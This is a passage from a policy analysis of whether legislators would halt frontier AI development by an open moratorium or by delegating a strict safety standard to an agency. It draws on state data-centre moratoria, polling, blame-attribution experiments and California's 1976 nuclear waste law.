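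Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, found that legislators in 15 states had introduced moratoria by mid-July, but only the bills in Maine and New York had passed both chambers. Neither governor had signed, so no statewide law had resulted. The record up to then suggests only that a popular pause can win open votes in a legislature.

### Town boards and county governments

Local governments have gone further. Long and Webb count dozens of municipalities, in Republican and Democratic states, that have passed moratoria. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July. In New York, the town board of Lysander voted for a six-month pause to review its zoning laws after a developer proposed a 300-megawatt data centre. Senator Rachel May, who represents the town, said the data centre would use about twice as much water as the whole town does now.

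Board members in a town of 23,000 can't easily hide from their neighbours, so Lysander fits the idea that officials will vote openly for a popular restriction. Yet residents who had organised for the local pause then asked for a statewide one. May thought it unreasonable to expect a town board to work out where 300 megawatts would come from. So even where the restriction was popular, people wanted a higher, more expert level of government to make the harder decisions, and did not seem to mind that their own board would have less responsibility.

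### Why a halt to AI may be different

A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans oppose building data centres in their area, including more than 60% of Republicans. As a rough illustration, suppose every opponent would credit a legislator for a pause and everybody else would blame her. She would then get almost three times as much credit as blame, enough to make an open vote better for her than delegation on the shares used earlier. But if the people who lost from the pause reacted twice as strongly, the ratio would fall to about one and a half, and delegation would be better. Gallup also asked about construction nearby rather than a statewide pause, so either choice could be better for her even in this popular case.

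A halt to frontier AI lacks several things that made the data-centre pauses popular. A resident of Tonawanda can visit the site of a proposed data centre, picture the noise and ask about her electricity bill. Advocates of an AI halt worry about a catastrophe that has not happened, caused by a model that nobody has built. In the New York debate, senators talked mostly about power, water and household bills, so their votes are weak evidence of whether constituents would reward them for preventing a loss of control over AI.

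The two state pauses were also short and left most of the industry unaffected. All existing data centres in New York could keep running. Bill A's pause would last three years and cover every leading developer's next model. Legislators could soften it by exempting training that had already begun, much as the New York bill exempts buildings under construction. But because there are only a few frontier developers, a handful of exemptions might leave nothing to pause.

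A company that cannot build a data centre near Buffalo can also try another state, such as Pennsylvania. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275. A state pause therefore does less harm to the industry, and people who use AI will notice no difference. The state's own construction workers lose more because the jobs can move away, which is why the unions objected. A national halt, such as the federal data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, would prevent companies from moving to another state and so give them much more reason to fight it.

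The only way left to escape a pause is to move abroad, and politicians treat that very differently from a move to Pennsylvania. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helps lead his party's House commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Most Republicans in Congress shared the worry. Yet Nancy Mace, a Republican representative from South Carolina, supported a pause on data centres in her own state. A politician can oppose a local data centre without seeming to concede anything to a rival country, but she cannot support a halt to AI itself without giving that impression.

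Legislators' willingness to vote for data-centre pauses may partly extend to a pause on AI. Long and Webb attribute some of the opposition to data centres to general unease about AI. Sanders told their publication that people increasingly wanted to slow the process down because of AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children's mental health, and because of "existential threats as well". Legislators who have already voted for one pause may find it easier to defend another. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, said the industry's real worry about New York was the precedent.

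### What polls can say about the two bills

Surveys about AI suggest that the public is cautious, though they do not show which bill it would prefer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a survey of about 2,000 US adults in October 2025. Some 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

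The 64% combines two groups that would split over the bills. People who want development to wait for proof of safety are asking for something close to a strict version of Bill B. Those who never want development would presumably prefer a ban, perhaps a more lasting one than Bill A. A legislator could therefore cite the figure in support of either bill.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults. Eighty percent preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is strong support for rules, but it doesn't show support for halting development. Someone who likes a standard that delays a model by two months might strongly oppose one that no developer can meet.

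Neither survey asked people to choose between a dated pause and a safety standard. Both came before the moratoria of 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. A more useful poll would describe Bill A to half its respondents and Bill B to the other half, then tell a random part of the second group that no developer can currently pass the test. If support for Bill B fell sharply among those people, its popularity would depend on voters not expecting a halt. If support stayed high, legislators would have less reason to hide what the standard does. The poll should also ask how much the issue would affect people's votes, since a legislator gains few votes from a popular position if people vote on other issues.

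## Whether voters blame legislators who delegate

Blame shifting works only if voters forgive a legislator for empowering the agency that hurts them, and it isn't obvious why they should. A legislator who votes for Bill B chooses to let an agency stop AI development, and she can read public assessments of how few developers would pass a strict test. If the agency then stops development, a voter who loses a job could reasonably blame her for the whole loss. She would take all the blame and perhaps only part of the credit, so she would gain nothing by delegating.

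### How an expert agency provides an excuse

In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan (2011) modelled a legislator who can either set policy herself or leave it to an expert bureaucrat. She weighs how each choice would affect policy and her chances of re-election. Under some conditions, voters cannot tell why she delegated, which gives her plausible deniability she would not have if she set the policy herself.

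An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Fox and Jordan's model, shows how this can work. Suppose voters want AI development stopped only if it is truly dangerous, which nobody will know until an agency investigates. An open-minded representative wants the same, while a committed one wants a halt whatever the evidence. Voters think there is an 80% chance that their representative is open-minded. Unlike the voters, she knows which type she is and whether the agency's head will follow the evidence or order a halt regardless. An open-minded representative delegates only if the head will follow the evidence, and a committed one only if the head will order a halt.

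Suppose voters think there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify a halt, and that 80 of every 100 representatives are open-minded while 20 are committed to a halt whatever the evidence. If their representative votes openly for a halt before anyone investigates, voters can tell that she is committed, because an open-minded one would think a halt probably unnecessary. If an agency orders the halt instead, it may have found a real danger. This would happen under 24 of the open-minded representatives (30% of 80), while all 20 committed ones would have an agency that orders a halt. Voters therefore conclude that there is a 55% chance that theirs is open-minded. If they think a challenger has only a 30% chance of being open-minded, they re-elect her, which means a committed representative can get a halt and keep her seat.

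The excuse fails when voters think a halt is very unlikely to be justified. If they had put the chance of danger at 5%, agencies would have ordered a halt for only 4 open-minded representatives, compared with 20 committed ones. Voters who saw their representative's agency order a halt would put the chance that she was open-minded at 17% (4 of 24) and vote her out.

Voters can still gain from delegation even though it lets some representatives deceive them. If Congress could not delegate and every member cared most about keeping her seat, all of them would vote against a halt. That would be the right decision 70% of the time if the chance of danger was 30%. With delegation, open-minded representatives would always make the right decision and committed ones would make it 30% of the time, for an overall rate of 86%. But if the chance of danger was 15%, delegation would produce the right decision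 83% of the time, compared with 85% without it. The agency's knowledge would be worth less because voters would already have a good idea of whether a halt was needed. Fox and Jordan likewise conclude that voters are sometimes better off when legislators have less freedom to delegate.

The excuse also depends on the agency learning something that Congress did not know. If METR and others had already published strong evidence that no developer could pass the strict test the statute required, voters would learn nothing new about the danger from the agency's refusal. They could work out that the legislator had known the agency would refuse.

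An agency might also act in ways she did not intend. *Plausible deniability*, a formal model of corruption, includes "rogue agents" who sometimes break the rules without any instruction from a politician. Voters can therefore rationally re-elect a politician after wrongdoing, because she may have had no part in it. In the model, politicians are also more likely to use agents for wrongdoing when they expect voters to be lenient. A legislator who voted for Bill B could similarly claim that the agency had read "safe" more strictly than she intended, but only if the statute allowed a looser reading.

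### Sharing 20 points

The models explain why voters could reasonably forgive a legislator who delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people do so by having students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Each group had 20 points to share, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, choose an unfair split that gave nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two players, the receivers, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

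When the first player chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the second player chose it, they took 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the second player. Delegating therefore reduced the first player's punishment by 69%, although he could have guaranteed a fair result.

Many players seem to have foreseen this. The share of first players who delegated was 17% when receivers could not punish and 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, because enough second players chose the unfair split. In another version, participants played ten rounds in changing groups. Receivers did not learn to punish delegators more harshly, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

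Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people assign responsibility according to how much each player raised the probability of the bad outcome. This measure predicted punishment better than theories in which people dislike inequality or punish unkind intentions. To apply the measure to Bill B, suppose people put the chance of a halt at 5% before the vote. If the bill's passage raises it to 40% and the agency later raises it to 100%, Congress accounts for 35 of the 95 percentage points, so its share of the responsibility is 37%. If everyone expects a strict reading, so that passage alone raises the chance to 90%, Congress's share is 89%.

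That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Bill B to secure a halt. Case 1, in which only the standard could pass, assumed that legislators would keep 40% of the blame even though everyone expected the agency to stop development. On this measure, a legislator would keep that little blame only if the halt was still in doubt when she voted.

The measure doesn't fit every result, however. In one version, the first player could delegate only to a die, which would produce the unfair split 40% of the time. A die can't be held responsible, so the first player should have borne all the responsibility for an unfair roll. Receivers took 2.98 points from him, about a third less than the 4.64 points they took when he chose the unfair split directly.

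### An agency with no choice

Hill's *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (2015) questions whether such games measure blame at all. Players may not think it wrong to split an experimenter's money unequally, and they may take points from others for reasons other than blame. Hill gave people short descriptions of a legislature delegating to an agency and asked how blameworthy each was. Even in a version where the agency had no power to change the outcome, people blamed the legislature significantly less than when it had brought about the same outcome itself.

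Hill's experiment is the most relevant to Bill B, and its result conflicts with Bartling and Fischbacher's measure. Under that measure, the legislature should have received all the blame, because a powerless agency does not make a bad outcome more likely. If voters react as Hill's readers did, a standard that everyone knew no developer could meet might still shield a legislator from some blame. But Hill's readers were judging as outsiders. They had not lost a job or savings, and no rival candidate was trying to persuade them that the legislature was at fault.

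### Potholes in Normaltown

Larger experiments have examined blame for poor public services. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), James, Jilke and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in a fictional place, Normaltown. Participants rated the streets' quality at 9 out of 100 on average. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups of 250, told each group something different about who managed street maintenance, and asked everyone how much they blamed local politicians.

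| What participants learned about street maintenance | Average blame of politicians, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed it | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed it day to day | 80.6 |
| Managers in a unit of the local government ran it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 |

Politicians who delegated to a local government unit received about four points less blame than those who managed the work themselves, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a point to nearly eight. They still received 95% as much blame, so the reduction was much smaller than in the Zurich game. The effect of delegating to a private company was too small to distinguish from zero.

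Delegating did not reduce the blame on politicians compared with when participants knew nothing about who managed the streets. James and colleagues suggest that any mention of how the streets were managed may have made people think harder about who was responsible. A legislator who keeps telling voters that the agency stopped AI development could likewise remind them that Congress gave it that power.

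*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, as the researchers had expected because of cultural differences. The original study may have missed a real effect, or attitudes to private contractors may have changed.

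Americans also seem to spread the blame for a failure when more than one party is involved. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that they blamed public bodies less when a public-private partnership failed than when the government had provided the service alone. Poliscidata's *Administrators vs. Politicians* summarises experiments on federal programmes, including small business loans and food inspections. Participants were more willing to overlook politicians' failures when they could identify an administrator responsible for a bad result.

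In most of these experiments, someone had failed to do a job, but an agency that refused every application under Bill B might be doing exactly what Congress had asked. A legislator could blame a road manager for potholes without criticising the decision to repair roads. She would find it harder to blame an AI agency for applying a strict test she had voted for.

### German voters and bank rescues

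A bank rescue is closer to an AI halt in the size of the losses and the number of people it affects. After the European banking crisis, governments gave the European Union a leading role in supervising large banks. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, tested whether this arrangement would protect governing parties from blame if taxpayers had to rescue banks again.

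Researchers asked 1,724 people in Germany to choose between pairs of invented parties. Each party had nine randomly assigned features, including its views, whether it was in government, whether German or EU authorities supervised the banks, and how much of the cost of a bank rescue fell on taxpayers. Assigning the features independently let the researchers estimate how each one affected support. If blame shifting worked, a governing party should have lost less support after a taxpayer-funded rescue when EU rather than German authorities supervised the banks.

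Sadeh and colleagues found no such relief. In their main estimate, EU supervision made things slightly worse for governing parties, but the effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The harm was clearer in some subgroups. Eurosceptic parties in government lost more support after a rescue when the EU supervised the banks, perhaps because their supporters resented them for ceding authority to the EU. An American voter who dislikes federal regulators might similarly resent a legislator for creating a powerful new one.

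The average result is weaker evidence against blame shifting than it appears. Participants penalized any party whose profile included a taxpayer-funded rescue, opposition parties at least as much as governing ones, so there was little blame specific to the government that could shift to the EU. Germany's bank supervisor was also already formally independent of the government, so moving supervision to the EU did not take it away from elected politicians. The researchers describe Germany as a country where they were least likely to find blame shifting.

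They report that a rescue reduced support for governing parties by 12 to 18 percent. These figures seem to be raw coefficients from a probit model (a statistical method for yes-or-no choices), not percentages. A coefficient of −0.12 corresponds to a fall of at most about five percentage points. This doesn't affect the finding that EU supervision brought no relief, but it means there was less blame to shift than the reported figures suggest.

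### Whether legislators lose the credit too

In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) adapted the Zurich game to measure how much credit people lose by delegating. The receivers could raise the first two players' earnings by up to seven points without reducing their own. Students in the United States took part online.

Receivers gave the first player an average of 3.24 points when he chose the fair split himself, and 2.13 when he delegated and the second player chose it. He therefore seems to have kept 66% of the credit when he delegated, much more than the 31% of punishment that delegators kept in Zurich.

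But the receivers gave the second player about two points even when the first player had made the fair choice without him. Argenton and colleagues suggest treating about 1.9 points as the baseline reward for doing nothing. Above that baseline, the first player's reward fell from 1.33 points to 0.22, so he kept only 17% of the credit. They acknowledge that this baseline is speculative, but some adjustment seems reasonable because points given for doing nothing don't reward a decision.

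Politicians also expect to lose a lot of credit by delegating. *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation* (Dynes and Fox 2020) reports a 2014 survey of elected officials in American towns and cities, 5,370 of whom answered at least some of the questions. Fox had also co-written the model of plausible deniability. The officials read about a fictional councillor, Mr Jones, who faced an election in three months. His council had to decide whether to let a developer replace a green space with shops. It could vote or leave the decision to the zoning commission, which was equally likely to approve or reject the project.

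Dynes and Fox expected officials to favour delegation most when any decision would anger a large group. They asked some officials what would best help Jones win re-election and others what he would probably do. When Jones's constituents were split 51 to 49, 70.5% of officials chose delegation over a direct vote, compared with 64.2% when the split was 80 to 20. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the fact that most officials chose delegation even at 80 to 20 suggests that many had other reasons to delegate. A few mentioned that their zoning boards always handled such cases.

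The officials then estimated how a voter who wanted to keep the green space would react to learning what Jones had done, on a scale from −10 (much less likely to support him) to +10 (much more likely).

| Result for the voter | Jones votes directly | The commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| The green space survives | +4.9 | +0.8 |
| The developer builds the shops | −5.0 | −2.5 |

On average, the officials thought that delegating would halve the blame but remove 84% of the credit. Dynes and Fox had predicted the opposite. If voters who wanted the shops reacted in the same way, a direct vote in the evenly divided district would cause almost no net change in Jones's support, while delegating would reduce it by an average of 0.85 points per voter. The officials' estimates therefore can't explain why they preferred delegation.

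Dynes and Fox suggest that angry voters may be more likely than satisfied ones to look into what a politician did. They ruled this out in their question by assuming that the voter already knew. If satisfied voters rarely find out, Jones has little credit to lose, and delegating could still help him by reducing blame. Officials may also think that voters expect a commission to make a better-informed decision.

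The experiments used different scales and measured different reactions, so their results are only rough guides to k, the share of blame a legislator keeps, and b, the share of credit. A dash means the figures above give no estimate.

| Experiment | Blame kept (k) | Credit kept (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, delegating to a person | 31% | – |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, delegating to a die | 64% | – |
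| James and colleagues, delegating to a local government unit | 95% | – |
| Argenton and colleagues, counting the whole reward | – | 66% |
| Argenton and colleagues, counting only the reward above the baseline | – | 17% |
| Dynes and Fox, what officials expected | 50% | 16% |

Delegation can turn an opponent of a halt into a supporter only if it removes a larger share of the blame than of the credit. The blame-shifting account gets strong support if legislators who delegate keep 31% of the blame, as in Zurich, and 66% of the credit, as in the reward game. A safety standard could then pass even if the credit for a halt was worth as little as 47% of the blame. Replacing the 66% with the 17% above the baseline reverses the conclusion, as does using the municipal officials' expectations. A legislator would then lose so much credit by delegating that she would support the standard only if she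 would also have supported the open pause.

None of these figures measures how much more closely organised winners follow a bill than scattered losers do, which was the basis of Aranson and colleagues' argument. The game players knew who had delegated, and Dynes and Fox told the officials to assume that the voter knew. A legislator could keep more of the credit than these experiments suggest if her supporters belonged to groups that followed the bill closely. AI safety organisations would probably do that, but the companies hurt by a halt would follow the bill at least as closely.

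### Accepting blame instead

A legislator also has to decide what to tell angry voters once the halt has begun. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, tested the options for elected executives, such as governors, using a nationally representative American panel and additional online samples. Participants read about real or invented crises in which the executive accepted blame, blamed others or did neither. Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it, and deflecting either had no effect on support or reduced it. Accepting blame seems to have helped mainly because it raised people's opinion of the executive's leadership.

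This does not show that delegating is a mistake. Miller and Reeves compared what executives say after a crisis, whereas Hill compared who made the decision. A legislator could benefit from leaving the decision to an agency and still do best to accept responsibility for creating the agency. Voters may also expect a governor, but not one legislator among hundreds, to take charge of a crisis.

*The Effects of Blaming Others for Legislative Inaction* describes six survey experiments in which voters thought less of legislators who blamed others, especially if the voters were independents or supported the other party. But blaming opponents improved the standing of the legislator's party relative to the other one, and the immediate electoral effects cancelled out. A member who denounced the AI agency might therefore help her party more than herself. The opponents in those experiments had failed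 to act, however, whereas an agency enforcing Bill B would have done what the statute allowed.

A legislator can criticise an agency without seeming to make excuses. Miller and Ruder (2019), in *Holding agencies accountable*, used a survey experiment to study whether citizens reward members of Congress for overseeing agencies when that oversight has political drawbacks. A member who held a hearing on the AI agency's refusals could present herself as doing her job. If voters rewarded her for the hearing, Bill B would give her a chance to win credit that Bill A would not.

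### From experiments to an industry-wide halt

Outside an experiment, voters often do not know how their representative voted. Three academics, who filed a Supreme Court brief in *West Virginia v. EPA* as Scholars of Congressional Accountability, wrote that voters can punish a member for a vote only if they know about the bill and how the member voted, form an opinion of that vote, and let it affect their choice at the next election.

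These conditions often don't hold. Most voters cannot name a single bill on which their House member voted in the previous two years. Even for the most prominent bills of the last generation, more than 40% of people, on average, were unsure how their member had voted, and another 20% were sure but wrong. Scholars have used this evidence to argue that forcing Congress to decide more issues itself would not make it much more accountable. The evidence also weakens the case for blame shifting. If most voters would never learn of a vote for an open pause, a legislator has less blame to escape by choosing a technical standard.

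A halt to AI might be an exception, because votes on prominent laws such as the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care reform, had discernible electoral effects. But the publicity around a halt would help voters trace a vote for Bill B as well as one for Bill A.

Party loyalty could matter more than either bill's wording. In experiments the scholars describe, people changed their opinion of a bill to match their party's position after learning how the parties had divided on it. If one party adopted a halt as policy, many of its supporters might approve of a vote for either bill, and many of the other party's supporters would condemn a vote for either.

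The Zurich game separates the effect of delegating from expertise, party and anything else that might excuse it, so it is good evidence that people punish delegators less. But the second player earned nine points by choosing the unfair split, which made him an obvious person to blame. Officials who refused to let a company train its next model would gain no such reward. Voters might see the officials as carrying out the law and blame the legislators who wrote it, or they might accept that the company had failed a reasonable test and blame the company.

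The experiments make it likely that a legislator would receive somewhat less blame for Bill B than for Bill A, but they do not justify assuming that her share would be as low as the 40% in Case 1. The English participants still assigned 95% as much blame after delegation, and by Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, Congress bears most of the responsibility for a halt that everybody expects. If k were 90%, even a legislator who kept 70% of the credit would be in Case 3, where the open pause is better for her.

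In a more direct experiment, participants would read about a worker who lost a job because an AI company cancelled its next model. Some would read that their representative had voted for a ban, and others that she had voted for a safety law and an agency had later refused the company permission. Half of each group would also see an advertisement from her opponent. In the second group, the advertisement would say that experts had warned before the vote that no company could pass the test. If the second group blamed her much less than the first without the advertisement, but about as much with it, Bill B would protect her only until somebody advertised the warning.

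## Two earlier halts that rested on an agency's finding

Participants in an experiment judge a decision a few minutes after reading about it, but a real halt can outlast the careers of everyone who voted for it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until its Energy Commission found that there was a proven way to dispose of their waste, and the Commission has still not made that finding. In 2008 New York began an environmental review of large-scale fracking and issued no permits for it in the meantime. State officials banned it in 2015.

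### Proposition 15

A reactor's used fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities had expected to reprocess it, so they built storage pools meant to hold it only briefly. Reprocessing did not become available, and the pools began to fill. The Supreme Court's 1983 opinion on California's law (on FindLaw) describes the resulting worries that badly stored waste might leak and that a reactor with nowhere to put its used fuel might have to shut down, which made nuclear power an unpredictable investment.

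*Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes Proposition 15, an initiative on California's ballot for 8 June 1976. The state would have permitted new nuclear plants only if the federal government's $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident was removed, and if the California Legislature found by a two-thirds vote that reactors' safety systems worked and their waste could be stored safely. Otherwise, existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60% of capacity, and later by a further 10% a year. At the extreme, nobody could have started building a plant after June 1979, and the last existing one would have closed by June 1987.

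Like Bill B, Proposition 15 set a standard that might amount to a halt, and the campaign was largely about whether it did. Supporters said that it merely required proper safety precautions. Opponents called it a moratorium in disguise, and they had $7 million to campaign with, against the supporters' $1 million. Voters rejected it by two to one. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the state's largest utilities, concluded that voters apparently found it too drastic. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)* now describes a yes vote simply as support for prohibiting new plants and limiting existing ones. The conditions did little to hide the halt once well-funded opponents had explained it.

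### The Legislature's version

Six days before the vote, three milder bills became law. One made new plants wait for reprocessing technology, another made them wait for a waste disposal method, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Existing and substantially built plants were exempt. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* calls the package a "middle choice" and suggests it may have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. According to the Online Archive of California, most utilities supported the laws.

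The waste bill became section 25524.2 of the state's Public Resources Code. LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019) reproduces a version that includes amendments from 1994. Under that version, no new nuclear plant may be a permitted land use until two conditions are met. First, the Energy Commission must find that "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The disposal method must be permanent, but a site need not be open yet. Second, the Commission must report its finding to the Legislature and wait 100 legislative days. If either house rejects the finding by majority vote in that time, the Commission must reconsider it. If the Commission reaches the same conclusion, only a statute passed by both houses can overrule it.

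This procedure applies only when the Commission is ready to end the halt. If it never makes the finding, the halt continues and no legislator has to vote. Supporters of Proposition 15, by contrast, argued that elected officials should decide how much nuclear risk the public must bear. Its two-thirds requirement would have obliged every legislator either to declare nuclear power safe or to share responsibility for closing the plants. The Legislature's bills spared its members that vote, as the blame-shifting account would predict.

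The bills also did much less harm than Proposition 15 would have, because they left existing plants alone. As a rough illustration, if every supporter of Proposition 15 had credited a legislator for enacting its terms and every opponent had blamed her, the credit would have been worth half the blame. With the shares in Case 1, delegation can rescue a halt only if the credit is worth at least 57% of the blame. Handing the same terms to an agency would therefore not have been enough, and legislators also had to reduce the losses.

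Exempting those plants also delayed any remaining losses. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), a staff analysis of a recent bill, records that the two exempt reactors at Diablo Canyon entered commercial operation in 1985 and 1986. Californians saw these new reactors start up about a decade after the Legislature had stopped approving new ones. The federal courts found that a new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build. A plant begun in 1976 would therefore have produced no electricity until about 1988, whereas people would feel the loss of a cancelled AI training run much sooner.

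### Did legislators mean to stop nuclear power?

A careful reader of the laws could have foreseen the halt. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* pointed out within months that the technology for reprocessing fuel was many years from operation, and that the new laws could therefore end nuclear expansion in California, as some of the initiative's supporters wanted. The Assembly committee that proposed the bills had published a long report on Proposition 15 and its alternatives, so its members almost certainly knew that no approved method of disposal existed.

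The section begins with a prohibition and then lists what would lift it, so it is hard to say that legislators hid the halt. But they could still describe their vote in moderate terms, as asking only for a solution to the waste problem. Some may have expected the federal government to find one within a few years, while others may have hoped that it never would. The known record of the bills does not show who held which view, so agreement between the two groups explains the law about as well as blame avoidance does.

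Expertise explains less of the delegation. Whether a disposal method works is a technical question, but section 25524.2 leaves the technical work to the federal government, and the Energy Commission mainly has to find out whether that work is finished. The Assembly committee's report stressed that the bills required only that the federal government choose and accept a method. Legislators could have written the same condition into the statute with little role for the Commission, although someone would still have had to decide what counted as "demonstrated".

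The indirect wording also had a legal reason, unrelated to voters. Federal law reserved the regulation of radiation hazards to the federal government, and in 1971 an appeals court had struck down Minnesota's attempt to set stricter limits on radioactive discharges. Courts might also have struck down a California law that stopped reactors because they were dangerous, but states had always controlled the economics of electricity. The committee's report described the disposal problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Its members may have believed that, but they would have had good reason to write it even if they didn't.

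### Sundesert

The first test soon came with Sundesert, a plant that San Diego's utility and its partners wanted to build in the southern California desert. In January 1978 the Energy Commission decided that the law's conditions had not been met. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused in March. According to a paper for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Energy Commission described its decision as advisory, made "for the benefit of the Legislature, not a final order". It would go on processing applications for new plants.

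This agency handed the question back to the legislature, whereas in the blame-shifting account an agency absorbs blame. Legislators could no longer point to a final refusal by officials. They had to consider a bill to exempt Sundesert from the law. Its supporters cited the 1976 referendum in which voters had defeated Proposition 15, and *Statement in Support of the Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant* (1978) argued that an exemption would merely carry out those voters' wishes.

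A legislative committee rejected the bill by nine votes to four. Hutchison's May 1978 newspaper report, *California may drop nuclear-power plans*, gives the plant's cost as $2.3 billion, which critics thought its sponsors could not afford. Critics also objected to a plan to raise customers' rates in advance to pay for construction. Legislators who voted no may have been protecting customers as much as defending the waste law. Either way, nine of them voted openly to block a particular plant, so the first recorded vote on an actual loss did come from legislators.

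However, only a committee had to vote, so most members of the Legislature never had to choose between Sundesert and the law. Weaver's first strategy for avoiding blame is to keep a bill off the agenda, and a committee can do this for a whole chamber.

A nuclear engineer hired to work on a proposed plant had an obvious grievance, because he lost his job when the developers abandoned it. He is the nearest real counterpart to the worker in the AI examples who loses a job because a laboratory cancels its next model. He challenged the waste law itself in federal court. He won at first, but an appeals court ruled that he was not entitled to bring the case.

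### The Supreme Court accepts an economic purpose

Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978. A federal trial court struck down the waste provision, an appeals court restored it, and in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The result surprised many observers, according to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983).

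Justice White's opinion held that only the federal government regulates the safety of nuclear plants, so a state cannot halt construction over its own safety concerns. But a state may decide whether it needs a plant and whether the plant is worth the money. The utilities argued that California's economic reasons were a pretext, and pointed to the law's origins in the fight over Proposition 15. White replied that the evidence could be read in different ways and that the Court should not try to discover California's "true motive". He accepted the state's stated economic purpose.

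A political scientist can't rely on the stated purpose as a court can. The ruling made that purpose legally valuable, so it is poor evidence of what legislators wanted. The same problem would arise with an AI bill whose sponsors worded it to survive a lawsuit.

The case also shows how much an agency's finding depends on the question it has to answer. In 1977 an environmental group asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that permanent disposal was possible. The NRC refused because it thought progress on disposal was good enough and temporary storage was available. A few months later, California's commission looked at the same science and made a negative finding. It had to decide whether a demonstrated and approved method existed, and progress towards one did not count. Under Bill B, an AI agency could face the same choice between accepting a developer's progress on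 safety and requiring proof that the model is safe.

Congress came close to ending California's halt while the case was pending. In 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment declaring that a new federal waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed the amendment, and the bill's manager there said this was to make sure that the law did not override the states. Had the amendment survived, it might have reopened California to new reactors without a vote by the state legislature.

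### Fifty years without the finding

The Energy Commission reached the same negative conclusion in 2005, and it has never made the finding that would lift the halt. The federal government was supposed to start collecting used fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site for the country's nuclear waste, but the project ran into legal, technical and managerial trouble. Meanwhile, another part of California's code still makes it state policy to encourage nuclear energy wherever feasible.

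Legislators have tried several times to change the law. In 2008, some sought to replace the moratorium with a ban on plants in earthquake zones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. Plural Policy's *AB 1776* lists what was probably that bill, which failed at its first committee hearing. Christie's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), an article for the Sierra Club, which opposes new nuclear plants, reports that in April 2026 the Assembly's Natural Resources Committee killed a bill to allow small reactors. A second bill would have exempted modern designs licensed after 2004, but its author turned it into a request for a study after seeing the first one fail.

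The study bill was far more popular. GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) shows that the Assembly approved its final version by 71 votes to 1 in August, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The Energy Commission now has until January 2028 to assess nuclear power's potential and recommend changes to the 1976 law. The halt remains in place because the commission has not made the required finding, and legislators have now asked the same commission to advise them on whether to keep it. They could reasonably want its analysis, since energy costs have changed a great deal in 50 years. The study also lets members avoid a vote on the halt before the next election.

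Critics now mostly blame the law itself. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (Independent Institute, 2026), which argues for repeal, calls it a ban. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that state lawmakers prohibited new plants until the federal government found somewhere to store the waste. Neither attributes the halt to the Energy Commission. Christie credits the state of California with bringing "common sense" to the industry. If the agency was supposed to take the blame, it hasn't. But after half a century, almost nobody can connect the law with a particular legislator, which a voter would need to do to punish one.

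It is also uncertain how much the law has stopped. The trial court found that the utilities would revive their nuclear plans if the law and certain other provisions were struck down. But the utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not try again in California unless the courts also struck down most of the state's certification system. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that no utility or independent power producer in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in more nuclear plants, because of their cost. Cavanagh is not neutral, since he helped write the brief that defended the law in 1983. If he is right, the halt survived partly because it cost the industry little. Developers are spending enormous sums on frontier AI, so halting it would cost them a lot.

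### New York's unfinished review

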